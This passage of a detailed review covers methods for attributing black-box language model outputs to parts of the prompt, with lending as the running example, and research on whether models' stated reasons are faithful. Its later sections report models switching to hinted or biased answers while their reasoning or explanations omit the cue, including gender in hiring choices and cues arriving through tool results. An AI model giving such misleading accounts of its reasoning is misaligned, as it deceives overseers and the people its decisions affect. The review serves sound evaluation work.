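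*PromptExp* masks one token of the prompt at a time and compares three ways to score the effect on the model's output. The first is the average fall in the log probability of the original answer's tokens, and it is the only one that needs more than the model's text output. The second converts the original and new answers into embeddings and measures how far their meanings differ. The third counts the tokens that the two answers share.

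To test the scores, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 to label sentences as positive or negative. They took whichever part of the prompt had scored higher, the sentence or the instruction, and replaced its highest-scored words with random ones. Then they did the same with its lowest-scored words. If the scores are good, the label should change often in the first case and rarely in the second.

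| How the change is scored | GPT-3.5, top words | GPT-3.5, bottom words | Llama-2, top words | Llama-2, bottom words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in meaning | 70% | 8% | 68% | 29% |
| Shared tokens | 55% | 5% | 53% | 38% |
| Log probabilities | 63% | 9% | 60% | 37% |

Difference in meaning did best on both models. On Llama-2 it also did slightly better than the stronger of two gradient-based methods. Those two methods changed the label in 68 and 32 per cent of cases. This result is encouraging for firms with black-box access, at least on a simple task.

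The tests may understate how well log probabilities work. GPT-3.5 returned them only for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and when an original token dropped out of the 20, the researchers recorded its value as zero. Because a log probability of zero means certainty, the formula as written treats a token that has become very unlikely as certain to appear.

A one-word label is also about the easiest output to compare. In a second test, the researchers added "Give a short answer" to other prompts and checked whether the phrase scored higher when it shortened the answer more. With the difference-in-meaning score, the correlation was 0.33 on Llama-2 and 0.20 on GPT-3.5, so the phrase's score was only weakly related to how much it shortened the answer.

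These tests used a temperature of 0. Customers of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models often can't set that, so they need another way to separate the effect of a change from random variation.

Rauba and colleagues built Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA) to test whether each token in a prompt affects a model's answers. For each token, they compare a set of answers to the original prompt with a set of answers to a version in which that token is changed, and use a statistical test to judge whether the sets differ by more than chance would explain. The method makes no assumption about how the model's outputs are distributed.

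In a simple version of such a test, with invented numbers, a lender runs the full loan prompt 20 times and gets 18 refusals. It changes one sentence, runs the new prompt 20 times and gets 11 refusals. It then pools the 40 results, splits them at random into two groups of 20, and repeats the split thousands of times. The groups differ by seven or more refusals in about 3 per cent of the splits, so the sentence probably affects the decision. The same procedure works for whole letters if the lender replaces the count of refusals with a measure of how much the texts differ.

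If every token is tested this way at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a prompt of 300 irrelevant tokens would yield about 15 apparent effects by chance. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, and the lender's result of 3 per cent would then be far from significant. Thousands of runs can also make a trivial effect statistically significant, so a useful report needs the size of each effect as well, which DBSA can supply for the top tokens.

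Rauba and colleagues argue that their task is too new for benchmark comparisons, and they support DBSA with illustrative examples and ablations (experiments that vary the method's own settings). The case for comparing sets of outputs is sound regardless, but illustrative examples can't show that DBSA finds the influential tokens more often than a simpler method would.

### Searching for combinations

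Masking words singly misses pairs such as "doctor" and "patient". To find them, JoPA, which Chang and colleagues first called XPrompt, searches for the set of tokens whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the original answer. Trying every set is too slow, since even a prompt of 100 tokens contains 161,700 sets of three. The search therefore takes a shortcut:

1. Compute the gradients once and start with the three tokens that have the largest.
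2. Swap one token in the set for one outside it, favouring tokens with large gradients.
3. Keep the swap if the original answer becomes less probable without the new set.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

The researchers tested this on Llama-2 and Vicuna, two open models with 7 billion parameters, using about 110 prompts from each of three datasets: general instructions, news and mental health counselling. On the news prompts, removing three random tokens left Llama-2's original answer 94 per cent as probable as before. Removing the three that scored highest in Captum, which tests tokens one at a time, left it 91 per cent as probable, and removing the three chosen by the joint search left it 60 per cent as probable. The search took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for the researchers' run of Captum.

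A bank can't run JoPA on a closed model, because the search needs both gradients and the probability of a fixed answer. But it can still remove parts of the prompt in pairs and measure the effect. A prompt divided into 12 whole facts and rules has 66 pairs, so 50 runs without each pair take 3,300 calls. This would detect the effect of a missed payment that appears in two documents, provided the bank measures the refusal rate instead of scoring every word of the letter.

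Regression estimates a separate number for each combination. Lauziere and colleagues divide a prompt into slots that can each hold a piece of text or stay empty. They run the possible combinations and fit a formula that predicts the model's performance from which pieces are present. The formula can include terms for pairs or larger groups of pieces. For the loan prompt, it could show the interaction of 0.60 between the missed payment and the rule as a separate term, whereas the Shapley value splits it between the two parts.

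The test used a single question, "3+2=". One slot before it could hold any of seven instructions or be left empty. Ten other slots could each hold a worked sum or be left empty, and five of these sums were right and five wrong. The test ran all 8,192 combinations on Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt's score was the probability that the next token was "5", divided by the same probability for the question alone.

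The separate effects of the worked sums explained 72 per cent of the variation for Mistral and 76 per cent for GPT-OSS. The best formulas with combinations of up to four sums explained 86 and 80 per cent, respectively. The wrong sums made both models perform worse, but a second wrong sum often did less harm than the first, which a formula without interactions could not have shown.

The instructions had odder effects. "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered GPT-OSS's score by 3.06 from a baseline of 3.32 but barely changed Mistral's. The score counts only the next token, so an instruction that led the model to open with a few words of explanation would score very badly even if the right answer followed. When this method is used for a credit system, it should score the final decision instead.

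The researchers checked their coefficients against Shapley values and found correlations of 0.97 and above. This agreement is limited evidence that the coefficients are accurate, because the two methods average the same results in similar ways and can miss the same behaviour.

Lauziere and colleagues expect their framework to work on closed models if the analyst marks each answer right or wrong and repeats every prompt, but they haven't demonstrated this. Their design would need 163,840 calls at 20 runs per prompt. A lender would have to use far fewer components or run only a sample of the combinations.

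### Prompts built from long documents

Many business prompts consist mostly of retrieved documents. *ContextCite* (2024), by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, identifies which passage led to a particular statement, using a surrogate model of the kind that LIME uses. *AttriBoT* (2024) sets out the steps. The analyst divides the documents into sources, such as sentences, and makes a batch of shortened prompts by keeping or removing each source at random. For each shortened prompt, she records the probability of the original statement on the log-odds scale. She then models this value as a sum of separate source effects, fitted with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small effects to zero.

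Lasso suits the problem because a model usually draws a given statement from only a few sources. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which uses the same approach, notes that it can therefore need fewer shortened prompts than there are sources. Leave-one-out always needs at least one per source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each from a news summarisation dataset and a question-answering dataset. They counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement at least twofold, and found that a small number of removals was enough for an accurate surrogate.

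Credit prompts may fit that assumption less well. If a sentence in a refusal letter quotes a rule, it probably comes from one source, but the refusal itself might depend on a dozen weak signals, and a method that pushes small effects to zero could drop most of them. The log-odds scale doesn't deal with interactions either. In the loan prompt, the missed payment alone raises the log-odds of refusal by 1.35 and the rule alone has no effect, but together they raise it by 4.39.

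The method also requires the model's probability for a text that the analyst supplies, calculated with the prompt she has changed. A service that returns scores only for the words the model has just written and a few alternatives doesn't provide this.

*AttriBoT* aims to reduce the computation that leave-one-out needs for long inputs. One of its shortcuts is a hierarchical search, which scores large blocks of text first and then scores the parts of only the blocks with the largest effects. For 20 documents of 15 sentences each, the analyst could remove each document in turn, pick the two with the largest effects and then remove each of their sentences in turn. This takes 50 removals, while testing every sentence takes 300. But if two documents state the same fact, removing either one alone has no effect, so the search never tests their sentences.

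Another shortcut is to compute the scores on a smaller model in place of the target model. *AttriBoT* found that the smaller the substitute, the less its scores matched those of the target model. A bank that can't get probabilities from its rented model therefore risks reporting scores that don't match that model's if it runs an open model on the same prompt instead.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends LIME and SHAP to long inputs, expensive model calls and free-text answers. The paper reports automated and human evaluations on summarization and question answering, and claims more faithful explanations than the available alternatives. In both tasks the answer lies somewhere in the supplied text, so they are closer to quoting a policy to a customer than to making a lending decision.

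### A surrogate trained in advance

The methods above call the model again for every new explanation. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) do most of the work once, in advance. They make 20,000 calls to the target model and use the answers to train a network. The network gives each pair of prompt and answer a number, called energy, that is low when the two belong together and high when they are mismatched. Some of the mismatched pairs in training combine fragments of one prompt with fragments of the answer to another, because without such pairs the network learned mostly to recognise the model's style.

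They then train a second network, the interpreter, to pick out the prompt sentences behind a chosen sentence of the answer. Training favours selections that fit the answer sentence well and leave out prompt sentences that fit it badly, with a penalty for picking too many. The trained interpreter can explain new answers without calling the model. A LIME explanation took 1,000 calls per prompt in the researchers' setup, so the new method needs fewer calls overall after 20 prompts.

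The saving has a serious drawback, since the interpreter never tests the case it is explaining. Rezaee and colleagues themselves describe the method as observational, not causal. Suppose a lender's letters usually mention income whenever income has fallen. The interpreter could learn to link the two and give the income sentence a high score for a refusal that depended entirely on a missed payment, repeating the error that the lender wanted to detect.

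One of the printed examples shows how hard such scores are to judge. Under the heading "fuel octane", someone asked what would happen if they put a certain fuel in their Nissan, and the answer recommended regular petrol. The interpreter scored the heading 0.88 and the question 0.12. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the same sentences, and it scored the heading 0 and the question 0.70. Only removing each sentence and running the model again could show which scores are right.

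### The deletion test

Most of the figures in this field come from deletion tests, in which the tester removes the highest-scoring parts of the prompt and checks whether the output changes. In the fuller version that Rezaee and colleagues use, the tester also keeps only those parts and checks whether the output stays the same. The result is how closely the output matches the original with only those parts, minus how closely it matches without them.

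For the loan prompt, a method might select the missed payment and the rule. The probability of refusal is 0.90 with only those two parts in the prompt and 0.20 without them, a gap of 0.70. If the method selected income and the rule instead, the probabilities would be 0.25 and 0.30, a gap of −0.05.

The test is partly biased toward methods defined by the quantity it measures. If the tester removes one part at a time, no method can beat leave-one-out, which ranks parts by how much removing each one changes the output. Similarly, JoPA searches for the tokens whose removal makes the original answer least probable, and that probability is one of its reported measures. Chang and colleagues also had the model write new answers and compared them with the originals, which is fairer because JoPA does not optimize for that similarity directly. JoPA's advantage was smaller in this comparison. On the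 news prompts with Llama-2, the new answers had a similarity of 0.84 to the originals after JoPA's removals, 0.90 after Captum's and 0.92 after random ones. On the same prompts with Vicuna, JoPA and Captum were almost level, at 0.772 and 0.775.

Testing an explanation by removing one part of the prompt at a time can also give a correct explanation a low score. When the missed payment appears in two documents, removing either mention alone doesn't change the output, so a method that ranked the missed payment first would be penalised.

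The choice of measure matters too. Rezaee and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to write short biographies from lists of facts and tested several methods on three measures: whether the new text still implied the original sentence, how similar the two were in meaning, and how probable the original sentence remained. Higher gaps on these measures indicate a better method.

| Method | Implied meaning | Similarity | Probability |
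|---|---|---|---|
| Trained interpreter | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| LIME, using text only | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Matching words | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Random choice | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.18 |

LIME beat the interpreter on every measure, so the interpreter's advantage is its low running cost. A lender with one disputed case would do better with LIME. The method in the third row just looks for facts that share words with the finished sentence, without using the model, yet it has the highest gap of all on one measure. It probably identifies the right facts, because the model was copying them. But since an explanation can pass this test without any information about the model, the test is weak evidence of how well a method would detect a hidden reason.

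Rezaee and colleagues call some of these comparisons circular because measures based on token probabilities favour methods that use token probabilities. They therefore use implied meaning as their main standard. This removes those methods' most obvious advantage, but another language model has to judge the implication and can make mistakes.

Removing or replacing words in a prompt can also change the model's answer because the prompt has become strange. A model rarely sees a credit file containing only a missed payment, or an instruction full of random words. Replacing words in *PromptExp*'s instruction could stop the model from returning either label, and a count of changed outputs would include such failures. A model can also fill in missing information from what it learned in training. When Rezaee and colleagues removed the relevant facts from the biography prompts, the models could still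 produce plausible text from memory, so a fact that shaped the first answer could appear unimportant.

Deleting words may change the output only because it makes the prompt strange, so the usual check is to compare against random deletions. If strangeness alone were responsible, removing random words would change the output as much as removing the chosen ones. In Chang and colleagues' counselling prompts, Llama-2's original answer kept 96 per cent of its probability after random removals, but only 71 per cent after JoPA's chosen words were removed. The evidence is weaker for *PromptExp* on Llama-2, where replacing the lowest-scored words with random ones still changed the label 29 per cent of the time. The comparison is also fair only if both kinds of deletion make the prompt equally strange, and removing "not" or a verb damages a sentence more than removing "very".

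Another response is to train a model on shortened prompts so that they are familiar to it. Chang and colleagues cite work that retrains a model on masked text before testing it. This changes the model being examined, and a firm that rents its model can't do it. Rezaee and colleagues instead periodically retrain their surrogate on the real model's answers to shortened prompts. This helps the surrogate imitate those answers, but the real model still has to answer prompts unlike the ones it normally receives.

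A lender can avoid much of this by replacing a fact with a realistic alternative, such as a payment made on time, instead of deleting it.

### Asking developers whether the scores look right

Some researchers also ask people to judge the explanations. The *PromptExp* team recruited ten software developers from industry and showed them scores from its difference-in-meaning method on Llama-2. Each developer had 20 minutes for three tasks, with one of the researchers there to help.

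The developers first rated explanations for five prompts. They agreed in 42 of 50 cases that the explanations were reasonable and accurate, and the average rating was 4.2 out of 5. Explanations for a 33-word programming prompt scored lower, at 3.5, and one participant complained that the results were hard to interpret when a prompt had many tokens. Business prompts are usually far longer than 33 words.

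In the second task, the developers looked at four sentences that the model had labelled wrongly, and found the scores helpful in 27 of 40 cases. The model had labelled one of these sentences, "It is a fun movie, but I do not like it", as positive. The scores were high for "fun movie" and low for the second half of the sentence. Finally, the developers used the scores to shorten two prompts, and rated the scores as helpful in 16 of 20 cases.

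The study is small, but the larger problem is that the first two tasks measure plausibility. A developer who finds "fun movie" a sensible reason for a positive label is judging whether the explanation matches her own reading. She might have approved of it just as readily if the model had relied on something else. Mixing in scores from another prompt or a random generator would have shown whether participants could tell them from the real ones. The shortening task comes closer to a real test because a developer can run the shorter prompt and see whether it still works.

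### Whether the scores survive rewording

A lender should also worry if a harmless change of wording changes the explanation. Suppose it rewrites the missed payment as "last month's loan payment did not arrive" and recalculates the leave-one-out scores. The payment's score falls from 0.67 to 0.30. Without that sentence, the two versions of the prompt are identical and the probability of refusal is 0.25, so the new wording must have lowered the probability for the full prompt from 0.92 to 0.55. The explanation changed because the model's behaviour changed, perhaps because the rule mentions a "missed" payment and the new sentence doesn't. The attribution method correctly revealed a fault in the lender's system.

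Scores can also change when the decision stays the same. Suppose the full prompt still produces a refusal with probability 0.92, but the new wording raises the probability of refusal without the rule from 0.45 to 0.80. The rule's score then drops from 0.47 to 0.12, although the rule and the decision are unchanged. This is plausible in practice, given evidence from 50 open models that small edits can disturb how parts of a prompt combine even when the output stays the same.

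Scores for single tokens are especially hard to compare across wordings. *PromptExp* adds them up to score a phrase or sentence, so a version with more words has more scores to add. If each masked word is predictable from its neighbours, every token's score may be close to zero even though the sentence as a whole determines the output. Deleting the entire fact avoids both problems.

A trained surrogate's scores may look more stable than they should. Rezaee and colleagues' networks take each sentence as an embedding, and sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Rewording a sentence will therefore tend to change the surrogate's scores very little, even if it changes the real model's output a lot. The scores will also stay the same after the provider replaces the model, until somebody retrains the surrogate.

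Most of the stability figures in these papers measure whether a method's average result is repeatable. Rezaee and colleagues repeated their text-generation tests with three random seeds, and the standard deviations in the comparison of text-only methods were 0.013 or less. Even with averages this repeatable, an individual borrower's explanation could vary. For a disputed refusal, the lender could write three or four versions of each important fact, have a person confirm that they mean the same thing, and run the analysis on all of them. If income ranks first in one version and the missed payment ranks first in the others, the lender shouldn't present either order as settled in the refusal letter.

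### Access and cost

The methods place very different demands on a firm and on its provider:

| Method | Access needed | Calls to the model | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking words in the system prompt | Text | A set of answers for each word | Averages over repeated answers |
| Masking tokens, scored by difference in meaning | Text | One for each token | Tested at temperature 0; needs repeats otherwise |
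| DBSA | Text | A set of answers for each token | Tests each effect against chance |
| JoPA | Gradients and probabilities | One gradient calculation, then one call per swap | Random search may find different sets |
| ContextCite | Probability of a fixed answer | One for each random removal | Random removals may change the scores |
| Regression on components | Text or probabilities | One for each combination; 8,192 in the test | Gives a significance level for each effect |
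| Trained interpreter | Text | 20,000 in training, then none | Repeats its scores, even if the model changes |

Few of the published figures come from closed commercial models. *PromptExp* ran its word-replacement test on GPT-3.5. Rezaee and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare ways of training their surrogate and to check whether the interpreter's choices agreed with the ratings of other language models, but their deletion tests used Llama and Gemma, which they treated as closed. The figures for JoPA, ContextCite and the regression framework all come from open models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. Banks now rent much larger models, many of which write out long reasoning before they answer, and a method's success on GPT-3.5 is weak evidence that it will work on those. The tasks tested were also very different from lending.

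For a single disputed refusal, a lender could skip most of these methods. It could divide the prompt into 12 facts and rules, then run the full prompt and each version with one part changed 200 times each, which takes 2,600 calls. Testing every pair of parts as well brings the total to 15,800. That is feasible for a complaint or a validation exercise, but hardly for every application.

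## Do attributions agree with the reasons the model gives?

A model that drafts a refusal letter also gives reasons for the refusal, and the lender can compare these with the results of its own tests. Researchers who have made this comparison found agreement ranging from no better than guessing to fairly good. Much of the difference comes from what they asked the model and what they changed in the prompt.

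### Stated effects compared with SHAP values

AlMarri and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on three financial tasks. The models had to predict whether a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year, whether a borrower would repay a loan, and whether a finance worker in Hong Kong would fail to renew a licence within a month. Each prompt listed the facts of one case and asked for a probability. They then computed SHAP values for 250 cases from each dataset, which took about 440 model calls per loan application and roughly 1.3 million calls for the whole study.

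Separately, they gave each model the name of one feature at a time, such as annual income, and asked whether its impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. To get a comparable label from SHAP, they calculated the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values across the 250 cases. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as positive, one below −0.1 as negative and anything in between as neutral. They asked every question both with and without a request for a brief rationale.

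Random guessing among three labels would match SHAP 33 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of features on which each model matched, first without and then with a rationale:

| Model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loans (12 features) | Licences (15 features) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 → 65 | 67 → 67 | 33 → 40 | 50.0 → 57.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35 → 30 | 42 → 58 | 60 → 53 | 45.6 → 47.2 |
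| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15 → 30 | 33 → 25 | 27 → 33 | 25.0 → 29.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 → 20 | 25 → 58 | 27 → 33 | 28.9 → 37.2 |

Only Gemma did clearly better than guessing. The mismatches also included influential features. Qwen and Mistral both called the effect of the most influential feature in their bankruptcy predictions "positive", although its SHAP values fell steeply as the feature's value rose.

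Every model's average rose with rationales, an improvement AlMarri and colleagues call consistent, but four of the twelve individual results fell. The averages also weight the loan task, with 12 features, as heavily as the bankruptcy task, with 20. Llama matched SHAP on 21 of the 47 features both with and without rationales, so its average rose only because the matches were distributed differently across the tasks. Across all four models, matches rose modestly, from 69 to 78 out of 188.

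### How much the mismatch proves

A refusal letter gives reasons for one decision, while these models answered questions about features in general, without seeing a case. Almost any model would answer that a missed payment counts against an applicant, which could be true in general even if a particular refusal depended on income. The study therefore tests how well a model describes its usual behaviour, which may differ from how well it explains individual decisions.

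The word "positive" may also have caused errors. In the bankruptcy task, the positive class was bankruptcy, so a feature with a positive impact was one that made bankruptcy more likely. A model that took "positive" to mean good for the company would call the impact of high retained earnings positive and get the wrong label. In the loan task, the positive class was full repayment, so both readings give the same label. With rationales, three of the four models did score higher on loans than on bankruptcy, although the difference for Gemma was tiny. AlMarri and colleagues suspect a similar problem, that the models responded to the associations of words such as "profit" in the feature names. They suggest replacing the names with neutral ones, which would be an easy way to test this.

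The study's use of correlation can also mislabel features. A feature that shifts the prediction by only a tenth of a percentage point, but always in the same direction, can have a correlation near 1. The study would then mark the answer "neutral" as wrong, even though it would be a fair description. A feature that raises the prediction at both very low and very high values could have a correlation near zero and count as neutral despite its large effect. Choosing a cut-off other than 0.1 would also change some features' labels.

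The models were also poor predictors. The study measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a case that turned out positive than to one that didn't, where 50 per cent is chance. The best result was 67 per cent, for Gemma on loans. On licences, Llama and Qwen scored 44 and 43 per cent, which contradicts the study's claim that performance was consistently above chance. Poor prediction doesn't excuse the mismatch, because a model can predict badly and still describe itself accurately. But if the outputs had little stable connection to the features, there may have been no clear direction of effect to report.

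Finally, SHAP scores are estimates. The researchers averaged over only four random orders per case and filled in missing features from five typical cases, and they acknowledge that other settings could change the scores. If a feature's SHAP score differs from the model's stated reason, the SHAP score could be wrong. Changing the feature in a sample of cases and rerunning the model would show which is wrong.

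Together, these problems mean the study can't establish how often models give false reasons for individual decisions. But it gives lenders good reason to test a model's description of how it uses customer data before accepting it. The researchers advise against using such models for credit without further safeguards.

They also compared the language models with LightGBM, a conventional decision-tree model trained on the same data. The direction of a feature's effect was the same in both types of model for 55 to 60 per cent of features, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A lender that replaces a conventional scoring model with a language model therefore can't carry over the old explanations.

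### Changing the weights the model reports

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, reached a more favourable result with four commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Their method needs only text from the model:

1. Ask the model to classify a text, give a probability and list the factors behind its answer, each with an importance weight. Repeat this ten times and merge the factors into five.
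2. Change the weights slightly at random, send them back with the same text and ask for a new probability.
3. Repeat step 2 and fit a surrogate model that predicts the probability from the weights.

The models judged whether film reviews were positive, whether prompts were harmless and whether comments were hateful. The surrogate explained 16 to 42 per cent of the variation in the models' probabilities.

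In a second test, a language model rewrote each text to strengthen or weaken the factors. The original model then rated the new text and reported new weights, and the surrogate used those weights to predict the rating. The surrogate's typical error ranged from about 7 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model and task. In ten of twelve comparisons, it predicted better than a surrogate built from SHAP scores for single words.

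The two studies changed different things, which may explain why these results look like the opposite of AlMarri and colleagues' findings. SHAP changes the facts in the prompt, while LAMP keeps the facts and changes the weights the model reported for them. Suppose a model refuses the loan with probability 0.92 and reports a weight of 0.7 for income and 0.3 for the missed payment. The analyst sends back weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the probability moves to 0.93. The model has responded to the new weights, but the missed payment was in the prompt both times, so the test can't show whether the refusal depends entirely on it. A model that is good at following instructions might respond just as smoothly to weights for factors it never used. Including weights for invented factors would have been a useful check.

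The rewriting test changes the text, but the surrogate still receives the weights that the model reports for the new version. The test therefore mainly shows that two of the model's own reports, the weights and the probability, are consistent with each other.

Differences between the tasks may also explain some of the gap. The commercial models classified at least 92 per cent of the film reviews correctly, and a factor such as "disappointing plot" is close to a verdict on the film, while an applicant's income is much further from a loan decision.

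Chen and colleagues say they don't aim to establish whether the stated factors are causally correct. A lender could use their method to catch a model whose weights and probabilities are inconsistent with each other, but not to verify a refusal letter.

### Planting a cue in the prompt

Another kind of experiment adds a known influence to the prompt instead of using SHAP. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue.

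Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an expert. The models' answers changed, but their explanations gave other reasons for the new answers.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the experiment on reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before they answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete.

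Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in an average of 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79 per cent of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36 per cent of the time. Model size made little difference.

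DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in one study and 75 per cent in the other. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher average is not reliable evidence of progress since 2025.

The result depends heavily on the judge. For the professor's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 54 per cent of cases, while a keyword search backed by three other models found one in 97 per cent. The search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on the opinion. A lender would face the same question if a file contained a colleague's note recommending refusal and the model wrote, "A colleague suggests declining. Income has fallen, so I will decline." This mentions the note but gives income as the reason.

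Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so a few of the switches may have been random. An explanation need not mention a hint that didn't affect the answer. Young set the temperature to 0, which should have limited random switches.

The reasoning also mentioned the hint far more often than the final answer did. An approximate keyword count found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked only for one of four options, and a short answer leaves little room for reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a related analysis of 10,506 cases, found that 11.8 per cent contained no acknowledgement in either the reasoning or the answer. A refusal letter corresponds to the answer text,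 so a lender that keeps only the letter may lose the more informative reasoning.

### Cues in customer records

A bank is more likely to worry about influences in the emails, account notes and other records that its software retrieves than about a professor's opinion, which its prompts are unlikely to contain. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested cues closer to these records on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each cue revealed a user's preference, for example for liberal or conservative policies, and appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how an agent normally receives retrieved data. The cue was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

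The researchers counted how often a model that gave an answer matching the preference also stated in its reasoning that it intended to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, this happened less often when the cue arrived through a tool and when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between the two routes ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, though the cue was worded identically in both.

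They also tried two new system prompts. An instruction to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the difference on seven of the 15 models, but sometimes only because the reasoning became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the model that somebody would monitor its reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 percentage points. A bank therefore shouldn't count on an instruction to solve the problem.

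In each condition, between 43 and 58 per cent of the answers took the cued side, and a model that ignored the cue might do so about as often, since there were only two sides. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model had taken a firm position without the cue, but this doesn't prove that the cue determined which side it later took. Some reasoning may have left out the preference because the preference had no effect, which weakens the result.

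Conversely, a model's reasoning can mention the right factor without influencing the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines how much each written step changes the model's likely answer. Without a cue, responses from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, typically contained at least one step that durably changed the outcome, but with a cue, most contained none. The cue had mostly settled the answer before the model wrote anything, so the reasoning had little influence on it.

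*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to evidence that models can give misleading reasons even without artificial cues planted by researchers. Arcuschin and colleagues asked frontier models pairs of questions such as "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Some models answered yes to both and justified each answer, so at least one of the justifications must have been wrong.

### Comparing what the model cites with what changes its answer

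In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) make realistic edits to the prompt and count the factors that the model's explanations cite. In one invented example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing post. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. With the genders swapped and everything else unchanged, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

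Their method first has another language model list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and write versions with one concept changed or removed. The tested model answers each version 50 times. The researchers then calculate three quantities:

- The causal effect of a concept is how far the model's answer probabilities move when the concept changes. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same.
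- The implied effect is the share of explanations that cite the concept as an influence.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question, from −1 to 1.

For the loan prompt, removing each part in turn gives causal effects of 0.003 for income, 1.35 for the missed payment and 0.74 for the rule. Suppose 90 per cent of the letters cite income, 20 per cent the missed payment and 10 per cent the rule. Faithfulness is then −0.83, because the letters mostly cite income, which had almost no effect. If instead 5 per cent cite income, 95 per cent the missed payment and 60 per cent the rule, faithfulness is almost 1.

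Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give the range in which the true score lies with 90 per cent probability, according to their statistical model:

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
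| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The ranges overlap too much to say which model is the most faithful. All six scores are above zero, so the explanations carry some information, but they leave out a lot. In one medical case, the patient's mental state affected Claude's answer more than any other concept, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth as much effect.

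The individual examples are more useful than the scores. One question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose, saying that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the question was no clearer, but GPT-4o often picked one of the men. The references to wealth had apparently made it more cautious, but its explanation didn't mention them. Similarly, a model used in lending might send an application for manual review because it mentions a disability, but cite incomplete paperwork.

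A good overall score can also hide a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question because it cited the men's tasks, which influenced it, but it hardly ever mentioned their wealth, which influenced it nearly as much. A lender should check each protected or sensitive characteristic separately instead of relying on the overall correlation.

The method has the usual difficulty with related facts, and the language model that writes the edits sometimes makes mistakes. But it suits a lender with black-box access better than the other comparisons in this section, because it tests individual cases with realistic changes. It would also cost little extra, because a lender that makes 2,600 calls to test 12 facts and rules in a disputed refusal already receives a letter with each decision and only has to count what the letters cite.

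### Using a language model to explain another model

Many lenders will keep a conventional credit model and use a language model only to write the explanation. The language model must then explain a calculation it didn't perform. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained two credit models on 39,239 past loans from LendingClub, an online lender, with 24 features per loan. One was a logistic regression, which adds up a separate effect for each feature, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The regression coefficients and SHAP values supplied the reference rankings of features for each loan.

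In the first task, the language models received the ranking and had to return it in the same order. Claude made the only error in 3,000 outputs, changing "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". Such an error could seriously mislead an applicant, but ordinary software can catch it by comparing each name with the original list.

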